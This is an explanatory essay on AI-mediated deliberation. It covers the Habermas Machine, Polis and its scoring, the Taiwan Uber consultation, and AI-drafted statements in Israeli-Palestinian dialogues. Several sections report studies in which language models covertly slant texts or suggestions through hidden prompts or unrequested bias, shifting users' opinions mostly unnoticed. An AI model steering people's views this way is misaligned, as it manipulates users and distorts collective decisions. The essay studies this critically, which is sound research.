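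The shifts in the assembly also count against a simple political slant in the AI. Members moved toward some left-wing positions, including fewer prisoners, easier asylum, a higher minimum wage and net zero, but also toward national pride and opposition to free childcare, which are not causes of the left. The AI could still be biased in different directions on different issues, such as prisons and national pride. To measure the effect of such a bias, researchers have to vary it deliberately, as several later experiments on AI persuasion have done.

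### The wish to please and the wish to be consistent

Even if the drafts had no slant, members might have changed their ratings for reasons that had little to do with the arguments. They knew they were in a study about agreement, had spent an hour helping to improve joint statements, and then answered the same questions again. Some may have moved towards the group to be helpful.

*People shift their political opinions to match the room* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research in which people in simulated group chats often adapted their stated political opinions to the dominant view. Members of the Habermas Machine groups gave their opinions in private, which should reduce the pressure to conform. Members of the control groups also saw each other's views more directly than members of the mediated groups did, but their views did not converge. If a wish to fit in with known people were the main cause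 of convergence, the control groups should have converged at least as much as the mediated groups.

Answering in private may shield people less from an AI's influence than from a group's. *Как ИИ без давления способен менять мнение человека* ("How AI can change a person's mind without pressure"), a 2026 report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, describes an experiment on 165 people by a laboratory of the Russian bank Sber. It was modelled on Solomon Asch's conformity studies of the 1950s. Participants judged moral dilemmas aloud after hearing either six actors or what they believed was an AI, then wrote their answers down in private. In the groups with actors, 56 per cent of the answers followed the group aloud but differed on the private form. Participants who heard the AI changed their private answers too, and felt that they had decided for themselves.

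An AI that gave brief philosophical reasons moved people about as much as the actors did, while one that gave only its answer had much less effect. This may mean people were responding to the reasons, which would be a good sign for AI mediation. Or they may have trusted the reasons more because a machine gave them. MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, a research group's summary of a letter by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, describes a similar worry about the Habermas Machine. They argue that participants may have trusted the machine because it seemed objective, without understanding the choices that went into its design. Researchers can't test this with the main cohorts, since everyone in them knew that an algorithm wrote the statements.

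A wish to be consistent could have the same effect as a wish to please. A member who has just endorsed a statement favouring better political education before any change to the voting age may feel awkward about rating herself strongly in favour of votes at 16 a few minutes later. Tessler and colleagues found that the more a member endorsed the final statement, the more closely her later position followed the others' initial positions. They take this as a sign that a good statement helped people to shift. The same pattern would also appear if people adjusted their positions to match what they had endorsed, or if members already persuaded by the arguments then rated the statement more highly.

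Nobody assigned endorsement at random, so the correlation can't show which of these accounts is right, but a fairly simple experiment could. Half the groups would read the final statement and rate their positions immediately, while the other half would rate and rank the drafts first, as usual. If only the second half converged, endorsing would be the likely cause.

### One text as an anchor

People who read the same text may move closer in opinion simply because it gives them the same starting point. A short AI-written text can also shift the opinions of people who aren't in a group. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), an experiment with 2,004 people, those who saw an AI summary on a mock search page reported attitudes closer to the summary's stance than those who saw none.

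This explanation fits the control result well, because each control member read several paragraphs expressing different views and had no single text to converge on. It also fits the exploratory finding about human mediators, whose statements could serve as an anchor just as well as the machine's. It doesn't explain the drift towards the majority, because the statements tended to be on the minority's side of the median.

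Researchers could test for anchoring by giving some groups a statement the machine drafted for a different group. If the voting-age group converged as much after reading another group's statement as after reading its own, its members' reasons would have contributed little to the convergence.

The existing data may also contain some clues. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of deliberative polls, points out that two different processes can produce the same spread of opinions. Everyone may move the same proportion of the way towards the average, which keeps the members in the same order and suggests conformity or regression to the mean. Or some supporters and some opponents may reconsider so thoroughly that they switch sides. The invented ratings below, on a scale where 4 is neutral, illustrate this.

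| Member | Before | After, if everyone moves halfway to the average | After, if two members change sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Both outcomes contain two 3s, one 4 and two 5s, so any measure of the group's spread would be the same for both. Group agreement is even less informative here, because it is zero in every column. A researcher would have to follow each member to see the difference. Researchers could use DeepMind's published data to check whether members changed order more often in the mediated groups than in the control groups. They would need the control groups because random switching also changes the order.

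A change in how members rank from least to most supportive would not prove that they had weighed one another's reasons. But if members nearly always kept the same rank and only moved slightly toward the middle, it would be hard to argue that some of them had heard a reason good enough to change their minds.

### How long the shift lasts, and later experiments

All the position ratings described here come from just before and just after a session, so they can't show whether a member who switched to supporting fewer prisoners still did a month later. Members of the virtual assembly came back for two more weekly sessions. In the last one, they could have rated the first week's questions again in a minute or two, which would have shown whether their opinions had shifted back by then.

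No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat these before-and-after measurements with a current model. In their later paper on AI mediation and democracy, Tessler and colleagues described the 2023 results more cautiously, as a sign that "some amount of belief change occurred". The best evidence on opinion shift therefore still comes from one research team, one country and one old language model.

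It is hard to guess how a newer model would change the result. It might explain the minority's reasons more clearly, so that more people accept them. It might also be better at finding wording that everyone can approve without changing their minds, in which case endorsement would rise and position ratings would stay the same. More persuasive prose could also shift opinions further without offering better reasons.

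The study by Li and colleagues shows why a replication should measure opinions at several points. Between the first rating and the last, people moved by nearly the same amount in all three conditions, an average of 0.73 to 0.79 points, but those who talked to the chatbot moved earlier. They shifted by 0.42 points during the seven-minute task, compared with 0.24 for those who watched the video, and then shifted less during the group chat. If the researchers had measured opinions only before and after the task, they would have concluded that the chatbot changed people's minds more. The Habermas Machine might likewise only speed up a change that ordinary discussion would have produced anyway. A replication could check this by letting both kinds of group talk afterwards and then asking for their positions again.

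## Whether the machine's own slant moves people

DeepMind's tests for bias compared groups whose drafts happened to lean in different directions, and the results were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. A better test would slant the drafts deliberately. Groups would write their opinions on the voting age as usual, and researchers would then randomly assign each group to one of three drafters: one with the ordinary instructions, one secretly told to favour votes at 16, and one secretly told to favour keeping the age at 18. Random assignment makes the three sets of groups alike on average before they read anything, so a clear difference in their position ratings afterwards would have to come from the drafter.

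The size of the steering would be

steering effect = (average shift after drafts in favour − average shift after drafts against) / 2.

Suppose members move 0.5 points towards supporting votes at 16 after favourable drafts, and 0.1 points in the same direction after unfavourable ones. The slant then adds 0.2 points when the draft is favourable and subtracts 0.2 when it is unfavourable. The remaining shift of 0.3 points happens under both slants, perhaps because the supporters had better arguments. A before-and-after comparison with a single drafter can't separate the two effects.

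Coders would need to confirm that the drafts were slanted, and members should rate their positions again some weeks later. Some groups should also skip the critiques and the vote, to show whether these steps undo the slant. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on group statements, so the evidence on steering is indirect. It comes from cases where AI edits people's posts, suggests their next sentence, argues with them or joins their group.

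### A slant that nobody asked for

Language models can bias a text even when instructed not to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models short texts that people had written on contested topics. They asked the models to improve a post or turn an argument into a post, while preserving the original's voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers measured bias by subtracting the original's score from the new text's.

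When Google's Gemma 3 improved posts from Twitter, it tilted them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. It did this for both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, as well as for feminism and abortion, which suggests that part of the tilt is a tendency to sound positive rather than a political leaning. Most of the other models behaved similarly.

Such a habit could matter in consultations, where questions usually ask whether to do something. In DeepMind's virtual assembly, all five shifts with some statistical support were towards agreeing with a proposal, whether it was more popular on the left or the right. Chinchilla is a different and much older model, so the link is only a guess. Researchers could test this by wording half the questions the other way round, for example "Should we keep the voting age at 18?"

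A model's stated opinion is a poor predictor of how it will slant the text it edits. Across models and topics, the correlation between the two was only 0.41. On atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions but tended to slant posts against it.

Whoever runs the model can also change its slant. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added ideological viewpoints to the instructions, the slant in favour of abortion weakened, and even reversed, as the viewpoints became more conservative. They also found a pro-life slant in the explanations that the model Grok writes for posts on the platform X, and traced it to a single guideline from the company.

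The team did not measure whether any of this changed readers' minds. They explored the question with a mathematical model of a social network, in which people keep adjusting their opinions to what they see of other people's, after an AI system has edited it. If everybody starts with the same opinion and is equally stubborn, the model reduces to

new opinion = *λ* × starting opinion + (1 − *λ*) × [*m* × current opinion + (1 − *m*) × *ν*].

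Here *λ* is how stubborn people are, *m* is how much of an opinion survives an edit, and *ν* is the opinion the AI pulls everything towards. Suppose people start at 0.4, mildly against votes at 16, with *λ* = 0.2, *m* = 0.9 and *ν* = 0.8. The first edits raise the opinion that people see from 0.40 to 0.44, and people themselves move to 0.432. If the process continues, they settle at 0.514, slightly in favour. Repeated edits with a small slant can therefore have a large effect, provided that people average opinions as the model assumes.

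### Writing with an opinionated assistant

The closest thing to the missing experiment is a study of writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden prompts, assigned at random, slanted its suggestions toward either the view that social media is good for society or the view that it is bad.

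People who wrote with either assistant were about twice as likely to argue the side it favoured as people who wrote alone. In a later survey, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted survey answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. These effects are small by the usual conventions, but the task took only about six minutes.

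Few people noticed the slant. The assistant's suggestions seemed unbalanced to only 10 per cent of people whose views matched the slant and 30 per cent of people whose views it contradicted.

Convenience explains some of the effect on the posts, because people who wrote quickly followed the assistant more. But participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without help, and those who took four to six minutes still favoured the assistant's view. Good arguments don't seem to be the whole explanation either, since the posts favoured that view from the first sentence instead of moving towards it gradually. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people partly inferred their opinions from what they had just written. *Reactive Writers* (2026) proposes a related mechanism, in which writers adapt a suggestion to their own tone and experience and so adopt its framing in their own reasoning, though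 that study can't establish cause and effect.

The experiment did not measure opinions before the task, because the team worried that people would stick to an answer they had already given. It therefore shows differences between groups, not changes in individuals. It also doesn't show how long the differences lasted. The slant was much stronger than an accidental one would be, and judges found that 86 per cent of the assistant's complete sentences supported the intended side.

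Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman (who had also worked on the first study) and colleagues later applied the method to more divisive questions, including the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should vote. They published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026, and Science News described them in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side, and participants again tended not to notice. Warnings before or after the task made no difference.

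In the study, which had more than 2,500 participants, biased suggestions moved people more than ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. Members of a Habermas Machine group read a finished text, which is closer to a ready-made argument than to a suggestion, so a slanted statement would probably move them less than a slanted assistant would.

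Warnings can work better in a conversation. In the experiment behind *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot tried to talk people out of misconceptions. When people had no information about the chatbot's politics, their agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points (28 per cent less) after a strong warning that the chatbot was politically biased, and by 0.93 points (23 per cent less) after a milder one. My guess is that people who know a chatbot is arguing with them can discount its arguments, whereas someone in the middle of writing a sentence may not see which words to discount, but the tasks differed in other ways too. Even in the chats, more than 70 per cent of the effect remained after either warning, so telling people that an AI drafted a group statement is unlikely to protect them enough.

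These results also show that the missing experiment would be feasible. If slanted group statements moved people as much as the 2023 assistants did, people shown opposite slants would end up 0.22 + 0.19 = 0.41 standard deviations apart. The experiment would need about 95 people per slant to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, and somewhat more if members of the same group tend to move together. Detecting an effect a quarter as large would take sixteen times as many people, about 1,500 per slant.

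### When AI joins a conversation

AI can also change how people discuss politics without visibly changing their policy views. For *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues had 1,574 Americans chat online about gun laws in October 2022, each with somebody who disagreed with them. In some pairs, GPT-3 offered one person three rewordings of their messages. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged that person's right to a different view, and one was simply more polite. People could send any of these, edit them or keep their own wording, and they accepted about two-thirds of the offers.

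Their partners rated the quality of the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats. They were also 2.5 points more willing to respect political opponents and let them make their case, and about 6 points more willing if the chat ran its full length. Views on gun policy moved slightly in all the chats, but no further with the assistant than without it. The team contacted participants again nearly three months later and found no sign that the improvements had lasted.

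The assistant used techniques for showing that one has listened, and it had no side to support. The result is therefore encouraging about a drafter meant to be neutral, but it doesn't show what a slanted one would do. Argyle and colleagues confirmed that rewriting left the topics of messages unchanged, but that test would miss a message about background checks that had become slightly more favourable to them.

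Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, found the same combination in Britain and the United States. They used a language model to vary the tone, reasons and willingness to compromise in political texts. Improving all three made a high-quality reply 1.6 to 2 times as likely, but they found no sign that political attitudes changed.

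Even a model that argues for a position may have little effect. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had 266 people either debate a controversial topic with an opinionated chatbot or read a statement that a model had written. Those who debated shifted 0.12 points further than those who read, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.484). In the debates, the gap between the person's stance and the chatbot's fell from 3.46 points to 1.71, mostly because the chatbot's stance changed. Both sides moved more when the chatbot had personal information about the participant.

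A drafter that accommodates people this readily might drop its slant as soon as members criticise it. Members want different things, though, so the draft could instead move towards whoever objects most insistently. That would also be a slant, but the side it favoured would vary between groups, so it wouldn't show up as a consistent lean on any topic.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) reports another experiment, in which people's beliefs shifted across a broad range of topics after they talked to one of six AI models for ten minutes on average. The shifts came from discussing the issue with the model, not from thinking about it alone or talking to an AI about something else. The six models did not differ significantly in their effects. Comparing existing models can't show whether none of them had a slant that mattered or they shared one, as the models that edited posts largely did.

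In a study by Li and colleagues, more people changed their rating of a policy after talking to a neutral chatbot (30.1 per cent) than after watching a video, but opinions moved in the same direction after both. The researchers take the shared direction as a sign that the chatbot did not steer people. The study had no slanted chatbot for comparison, so it is hard to tell how strong a slant the comparison could detect.

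In persuasion experiments, the model argues for a fixed conclusion. The chatbot that corrected misconceptions, for example, reversed the views of 34.4 per cent of people who had no warning. A mediator has to find wording that people on several sides will accept, so its effect on their views could be much smaller.

### AI agents as members of a group

A single AI participant often does not change what a live group decides. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 281 groups had to choose the best city for a sporting event. A GPT-4o facilitator got members to share more of what they knew, but neither it nor a human facilitator had a significant effect on the final choice. In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), 24 Korean groups each had three senior members and one junior. An AI argued against the emerging majority in some groups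 and passed on the junior member's views in others. Across all the groups, including those with no AI, 80 per cent of decisions followed the seniors' preferences.

Several agents can have more influence than one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and AI agents in groups of 24 and varied the share of agents. In each of 40 rounds, everyone described the same abstract shape in a sentence, then saw the description written by a new, randomly chosen partner. The researchers measured how similar the final descriptions were, and how far people and agents had moved towards each other's initial way of describing the shape.

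| Share of agents | Number of people | Similarity at the end | Who moved further towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.70 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 | Agents, but not significantly |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 | People |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 | People |

With only three agents, the group agreed slightly better than people did on their own, and it used human descriptions, such as "a sitting rabbit". When agents made up a third or more of the group, people moved towards the agents more than the agents moved towards them. With 75 per cent agents, the group agreed about as well as it had with three agents, but its descriptions were lists of triangles and squares. People also agreed less with the group's final description as the share of agents rose, so a group can converge on a text that its human members don't much like.

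The agents had an advantage because they were copies of one model and described the shape in similar ways from the start. They also changed their wording less than people did. When Chen and colleagues told the agents in a group that was one-third agents to keep their own wording, the group agreed less, but the ratio of the agents' influence on its ideas to their influence on its vocabulary more than doubled.

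Judging by the numbers of participants, the study seems to have had one group for each share, so the threshold of a third could be peculiar to those groups. The task was also unlike politics, because nobody had a prior commitment to rabbits or triangles, and people earned more money the better their descriptions matched. Voters with convictions about the voting age would probably be harder to sway.

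Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, used a question closer to public debate, whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. Statements for and against filled a grid of 25 positions. In each of eight rounds, a participant at each position saw the neighbouring statements, chose the one the group would most likely agree with and rewrote it. The team coded the results as yes (+1), no (−1) or neutral (0), and measured polarisation as the variance of these codes.

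In grids of only Grok agents, polarisation ended at 0.36 when the agents had to express the group's likely consensus, and at 0.57 when they had to give their own opinion (p = 0.019, with 21 runs of each). The starting statements were the same, so the instructions affected how much the agents ended up agreeing. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) gives similar examples from human discussions, in which the AI's suggestions did little to bring different positions together when its task was to help individuals express their own views.

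The evidence from grids with people in them is much weaker. A half-human, half-AI grid ended with a polarisation of 0.20 and an all-human grid with 0.45, but each ran only once, and Gaubert and colleagues call these results preliminary. Participants wrote what they thought the group would accept, so the figures don't show whether anyone changed their mind. By the end, the mixed grid had no statements left against the claim. Polarisation falls when one side's statements disappear, as well as when two sides find common ground.

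### What carries over to a single group statement

The evidence on editing applies best here, because drafting a group statement also means rewriting what people have written. We should expect current models to slant their drafts on some topics even when told to be fair, and to slant them further if the operator's instructions are slanted. The members' votes and critiques provide some protection. If people noticed a slanted draft as often as they noticed the slanted writing assistants, there would be a 64 per cent chance that somebody in a group of five noticed a draft that contradicted two members' views and matched the other three's (1 − 0.7² × 0.9³). That person would still have to write a critique that got the slant removed. A milder slant would be harder to spot, though it should also do less harm.

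The attitude shift of 0.2 standard deviations that writing assistants produced is only a rough guide to the effect of AI-drafted consensus statements. Group members don't write the statement themselves, which should make the effect smaller. But they do criticise drafts, rank them and endorse a text that begins with "we", so they are more involved than someone who only reads an argument.

The amplification in the network model depends on repetition, which a single statement doesn't have. In the example with votes at 16, the first round moved people by 0.032, while the full process moved them by 0.114. The threshold of one third doesn't apply either, because the machine in a Habermas Machine session writes every statement that the group of about five people votes on, even though it makes up only about a sixth of the participants.

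For the same reason, the live groups that ignored their AI participant offer little reassurance. Their members could hear one another directly and judge the AI's messages against what everyone else had said. Members of a Habermas Machine group learn the others' views only from the draft. The opponent of votes at 16 can tell if it misstates her worry about parents, but she cannot check whether it exaggerates how many of the others want the change.

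## Polis: finding agreement among statements that people wrote

Participants in Polis can read one another's statements and see how people voted on them, which members of a Habermas Machine group cannot do. The open-source platform dates from 2012 and can handle hundreds or thousands of people at once. In its basic form, people write all the statements, so no machine searches for the wording with the highest predicted endorsement. But the organisers and the software's rules still influence which statements rank highest.

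### From votes to opinion groups

An organiser posts an open question, and participants answer it with short statements, each ideally expressing one idea. Other participants see these one at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to a statement, but they can add one of their own. In *Polis* (2021), Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain how the software uses the votes to sort participants into groups.

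Polis builds a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. A vote to agree counts as 1, a vote to disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people vote on only some statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.

If there are 100 statements, each person's votes are a list of 100 numbers, which is too many to plot. A standard technique called principal component analysis finds the two combinations of statements on which people differ most and uses them as the axes of a flat map. People who voted alike appear close together.

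The software then divides the people on the map into groups by *k*-means clustering. It places a few centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It tries two, three, four and five groups, and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best separated groups.

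### The group-informed consensus score

Polis scores each statement by its support within every group, not by its total support. If *A* people in a group agree with a statement and *V* people in that group voted on it, including those who passed, the group's estimated support is (*A* + 1) / (*V* + 2). The statement's score is the product of these figures over all the groups:

score = ∏ (*A* + 1) / (*V* + 2).

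Suppose 120 people vote on statements about the voting age and fall into two groups, 100 who mostly favour letting 16-year-olds vote and 20 who mostly oppose it.

| Statement | Larger group | Smaller group | Total support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools should teach more politics | 80 of 100 | 15 of 20 | 79.2% | 81/102 × 16/22 = **0.58** |
| People should vote at 16 in local elections | 95 of 100 | 4 of 20 | 82.5% | 96/102 × 5/22 = **0.21** |

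The proposal on local elections has more supporters overall, but its score is much lower because the smaller group rejects it. Multiplication gives each group, however small, something close to a veto.

The added 1 and 2 mean that a group with no votes counts as evenly split. Passes lower the score as much as disagreement does, so a statement that confuses a group is penalised like one it opposes. Scores also fall as the number of groups rises. A statement with 80 per cent support in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups but only 0.33 with five, so scores from different conversations aren't comparable.

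The score doesn't show whether people already held a view or were persuaded by a statement, because a standard Polis conversation doesn't ask them to rate their positions before and after. The score also favors safe statements as readily as the Habermas Machine does. In the example, the winning statement avoids the question of who should vote.

### How the organisers and the software influence the result

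Organisers usually start a conversation with seed statements, so that the first participants have something to vote on. These statements matter a great deal because about 90 per cent of participants vote but never write anything, according to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023).

Organisers can also remove statements they consider abusive, irrelevant or repetitive. Small and colleagues have seen moderators remove reasonable positions because they challenged the assumptions behind the question, and now recommend removing only abuse. However, keeping every near-copy gives an issue with many similar statements more influence on the map. A campaign that submitted twenty versions of one grievance could make the groups divide over it.

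The software decides which statement each person sees next. It picks at random, but some statements have better odds than others, in proportion to

[*a* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 2^(3 − *N*/5))]².

Here *a* is the share of voters who agree with the statement, *p* is the share who pass, *N* is the number of votes so far, and *E* measures how much the statement helps place people on the map. The last factor is 9 for a new statement and falls to 2 after 15 votes, which gives new statements a chance to be seen. But a statement with 80 per cent support appears four times as often as one with 40 per cent, all else being equal. A minority's favourite statement may therefore collect fewer votes, unless it divides people sharply.

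In large conversations, more than 90 per cent of the vote table can be empty. The software fills the gaps with averages, so people who cast few votes end up near the middle of the map. It then moves them outwards, a correction that Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues call somewhat ad hoc. Missing votes also make the scores less reliable. If only three members of a group have seen a statement and all three agree, the group's estimated support is 4/5 = 0.80, slightly more than if 80 out of 100 had agreed.

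Drawing the groups differently can change which statement wins, even if nobody changes a vote. Suppose the software had put 60 of the larger group's members in one group and the other 40 in a second group with all 20 opponents. If support within the larger group was evenly spread, the proposal on local elections would have the support of 57 of 60 people in the first group and 42 of 60 in the second, for a score of 0.65. The statement on teaching politics would have 48 of 60 and 47 of 60, for a score of 0.61, so it would no longer win.

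### Uber in Taiwan

The best-known Polis conversation took place in Taiwan in 2015 and concerned UberX, a service in which people drive passengers in their own cars. Volunteer programmers and activists ran the conversation as part of vTaiwan, a public consultation process on new laws. The question, preserved on vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客* page, was whether UberX should have to obey the same laws as taxis and car-hire firms. The instructions told people to begin their statements with "I feel" and explained that the aim was to find different groups and their shared opinions rather than to count people.

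Nearly 2,000 people took part, including taxi drivers, Uber drivers and people who had seen Facebook advertisements. About 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed about half of these as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. They removed more than they would now because Polis did not yet prioritise statements. After the software also excluded people who had cast fewer than seven votes, 98 statements and 1,238 people remained.

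Participants formed two groups, one for Uber and one against. There may have been more at first. Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* includes a translated extract from a 2016 article, which says that four groups merged into two within days. People may have been persuaded, but new participants and new statements can also change the groups.

Both groups agreed that safety came first, that UberX drivers should carry liability insurance for their passengers, and that the government should regulate the trade fairly. They also agreed that the government should respond to Uber while improving taxis, so that taxi passengers would get service as good as Uber's. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners, but they accepted a milder wording, that taxi services could be better. Small and colleagues reasonably argue that a poll with fixed questions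 could have missed this.

Some of this agreement, such as the insurance requirement, was specific enough to act on. The result is also fairly good evidence of found agreement, since people on both sides approved statements that other participants had written and no model had edited. But the participants chose to take part, so we can't infer what share of Taiwan's population held these views.

The consultation did not settle the dispute. Representatives of Uber and the taxi trade met officials in August 2015 to discuss it (transcript on archive.tw, 2015). Audrey Tang, who helped run vTaiwan and later became Taiwan's digital minister, summed up the consensus as a duty to pay taxes, display registration and provide proof of insurance, and said UberX had not yet met these terms. In another talk, Tang said that vTaiwan's existing process "doesn't work" for Uber, because the process had relied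 for its legitimacy on all the domestic stakeholders attending and agreeing.

The government then turned to heavier penalties. Fortune (2016) reported in December that the cabinet planned to raise the maximum fine from T$150,000 to T$25 million, a plan Uber called "a rushed decision, taken without consultation". Uber stopped its service on 10 February 2017, and about 200 cars circled the transport ministry in protest, according to *Taiwan Uber drivers protest fine hike as app halts service* (2017). The service resumed that April after talks with the authorities, as Toh (2017) reported in *Uber Is Back in Taiwan After a Two-Month Suspension*.

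A second fight followed over a regulation known as 103-1. At the end of the ministry's 60-day consultation, Uber insisted in a statement titled *Service Continues* that it had no plans to become a taxi operator. When the rule passed in May 2019, Uber complained that the ministry had ignored more than 7,000 comments on the government's participation website. Tang later said that Uber was running a registered taxi fleet that never undercut the meter, and that taxis no longer had to be yellow and could raise fares when demand was high.

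This outcome fits the shared statements about fair regulation and better taxis, but none of the statements with the most agreement was about fares. Cheaper rides were one thing that set Uber's supporters apart from its opponents, and the settlement took that advantage away. The consultation identified some terms that both sides could accept, and the government decided the rest through fines, negotiation and regulation over about four years. Small and colleagues present this as a case where Polis fed directly into government decisions, which is true of the agenda but less clearly of the final rules.

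### What language models added in 2023

Polis produces far more text than an official can read. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) mentions conversations with tens of thousands of participants and millions of votes. Turning such data into a report took people dozens of hours. In June 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, published pilot experiments on whether a language model could help. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were several generations older than today's.

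The researchers used a 2018 conversation from Bowling Green, Kentucky, in which about 2,000 of the town's 65,000 residents discussed how to improve it. Anthropic's model Claude could then read only about 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) at once, so it summarised the statements in batches and merged the results. Claude wrote in one summary that a group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis", which leaves unclear what the group thought. A newer version could read 100,000 tokens, enough for the whole conversation and its votes. It correctly distinguished a more progressive group from a more conservative one and explained where they disagreed. The researchers judged the summaries against their own analysis but did not ask residents whether they recognised their views in them.

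They also had Claude draft consensus statements from a summary. One suggested that the town's "infrastructure and public amenities could use continued improvement and investment". Another praised appreciation for diversity. No resident voted on these drafts, so the experiment shows only that Claude could imitate the style of a consensus statement. That style is a concern because almost any town could have endorsed these drafts.

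In a different test, a language model predicted a participant's vote on a statement from that person's votes on others. Its predictions were almost perfectly calibrated, so when it gave a 90 per cent chance of agreement, people agreed about 90 per cent of the time. Such predictions could fill the gaps in the vote table better than averages do.

A model can be well calibrated overall and still make large errors about a minority. Suppose a model predicts 80 per cent support for a statement in both of our voting-age groups, but the true figures are 88 of the 100 people in one group and 8 of the 20 in the other. Total support is 80 per cent, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. But the predicted votes, 80 of 100 and 16 of 20, give a consensus score of 0.61, while the true votes give 0.36. If Polis relied on these predictions, it would report agreement across the groups that doesn't exist.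 Small and colleagues warn that predictions may misrepresent people whose opinions don't fit the usual ideological patterns, and reject replacing participants with simulations.

The researchers then had Claude vote on the Bowling Green statements. Its votes were closer to those of the progressive group (p < 0.001). Organisers could easily run this test on any model before letting it summarise or draft, but passing would not rule out bias, because a model's stated opinions poorly predict how it slants the texts it edits.

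People can vote down a model's statements in a live conversation like any others, which is a safeguard, but a model could still flood the conversation with its statements. Small and colleagues ask what share of the statements should come from a model. They suggest waiting until people have voted on a statement to tell them that an AI wrote it, so that they judge the text and not its source.

Later projects added language models to the process. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes a project that used Polis to set an agenda for AI policy, then held a longer deliberation on one priority, with AI summaries, and ended with a set of guidelines. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that even 2025 models represented minorities less well in summaries.

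### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that used AI-drafted statements during the war in Gaza. From April to July 2024, a team worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations, to find out what Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could still say jointly after the attack of 7 October 2023 and the war that followed.

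The participants belonged to three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Palestinian citizens of Israel had their own group because the organisers did not want to force them into either of the others. Each group first held its own dialogue, with around 100 people across the three, and about 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue. Israeli Jews went first because the organisers thought it unfair to ask the less powerful side to take the first risk.

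People in the separate dialogues were asked which "red lines" they would not cross themselves and which they would not accept others crossing. One of the Israeli Jews' red lines was any justification of the 7 October attack. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed this, some worried that it would prevent anyone from explaining why the attack had happened. They talked it through and agreed that calling the attack morally right would cross the line, but that explaining its causes would not.

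Each dialogue followed the same four steps:

1. Participants answered questions anonymously on Remesh, an online platform similar to Polis, and voted on a sample of one another's answers. Software predicted the votes they had not cast.
2. The team selected answers with high support across the groups. It added others using the formula behind Community Notes, in case a mistaken prediction about one small subgroup had excluded a good answer.
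3. GPT-4 listed the separate ideas in these answers and wrote a clear statement of each, keeping the participants' words where possible. Native speakers checked the drafts, and representatives of all sides reviewed them.
4. All the participants voted on all the finished statements, with no predicted votes.

The main score was the lowest level of agreement in any group. If *a*(*s*, *G*) is the share of group *G* that agrees with statement *s*, the score is

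min agreement(*s*) = min over all groups *G* of *a*(*s*, *G*).

Minimum agreement is easier to interpret than the Polis score and can rank statements differently. If support is multiplied across groups, a statement with 98 per cent support in one group and 60 per cent in another scores 0.59, which is higher than the 0.56 for a statement with 75 per cent in both. Minimum agreement counts only the lowest support in any group, so it ranks the evenly supported statement higher, by 75 to 60. The organisers also named the groups in advance, so the result did not depend on how software grouped people.

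In the joint dialogue, participants voted on five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region.

| Statement, in brief | Addressed to | Lowest agreement in any group |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | World leaders | 92% |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | World leaders | 90% |
| International fund to prepare a comprehensive solution | World leaders | 93% |
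| Include civil society in peacebuilding talks | World leaders | 94% |
| Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | World leaders | 93% |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | Residents | 93% |
| End the occupation and settlement expansion | Residents | 84% |
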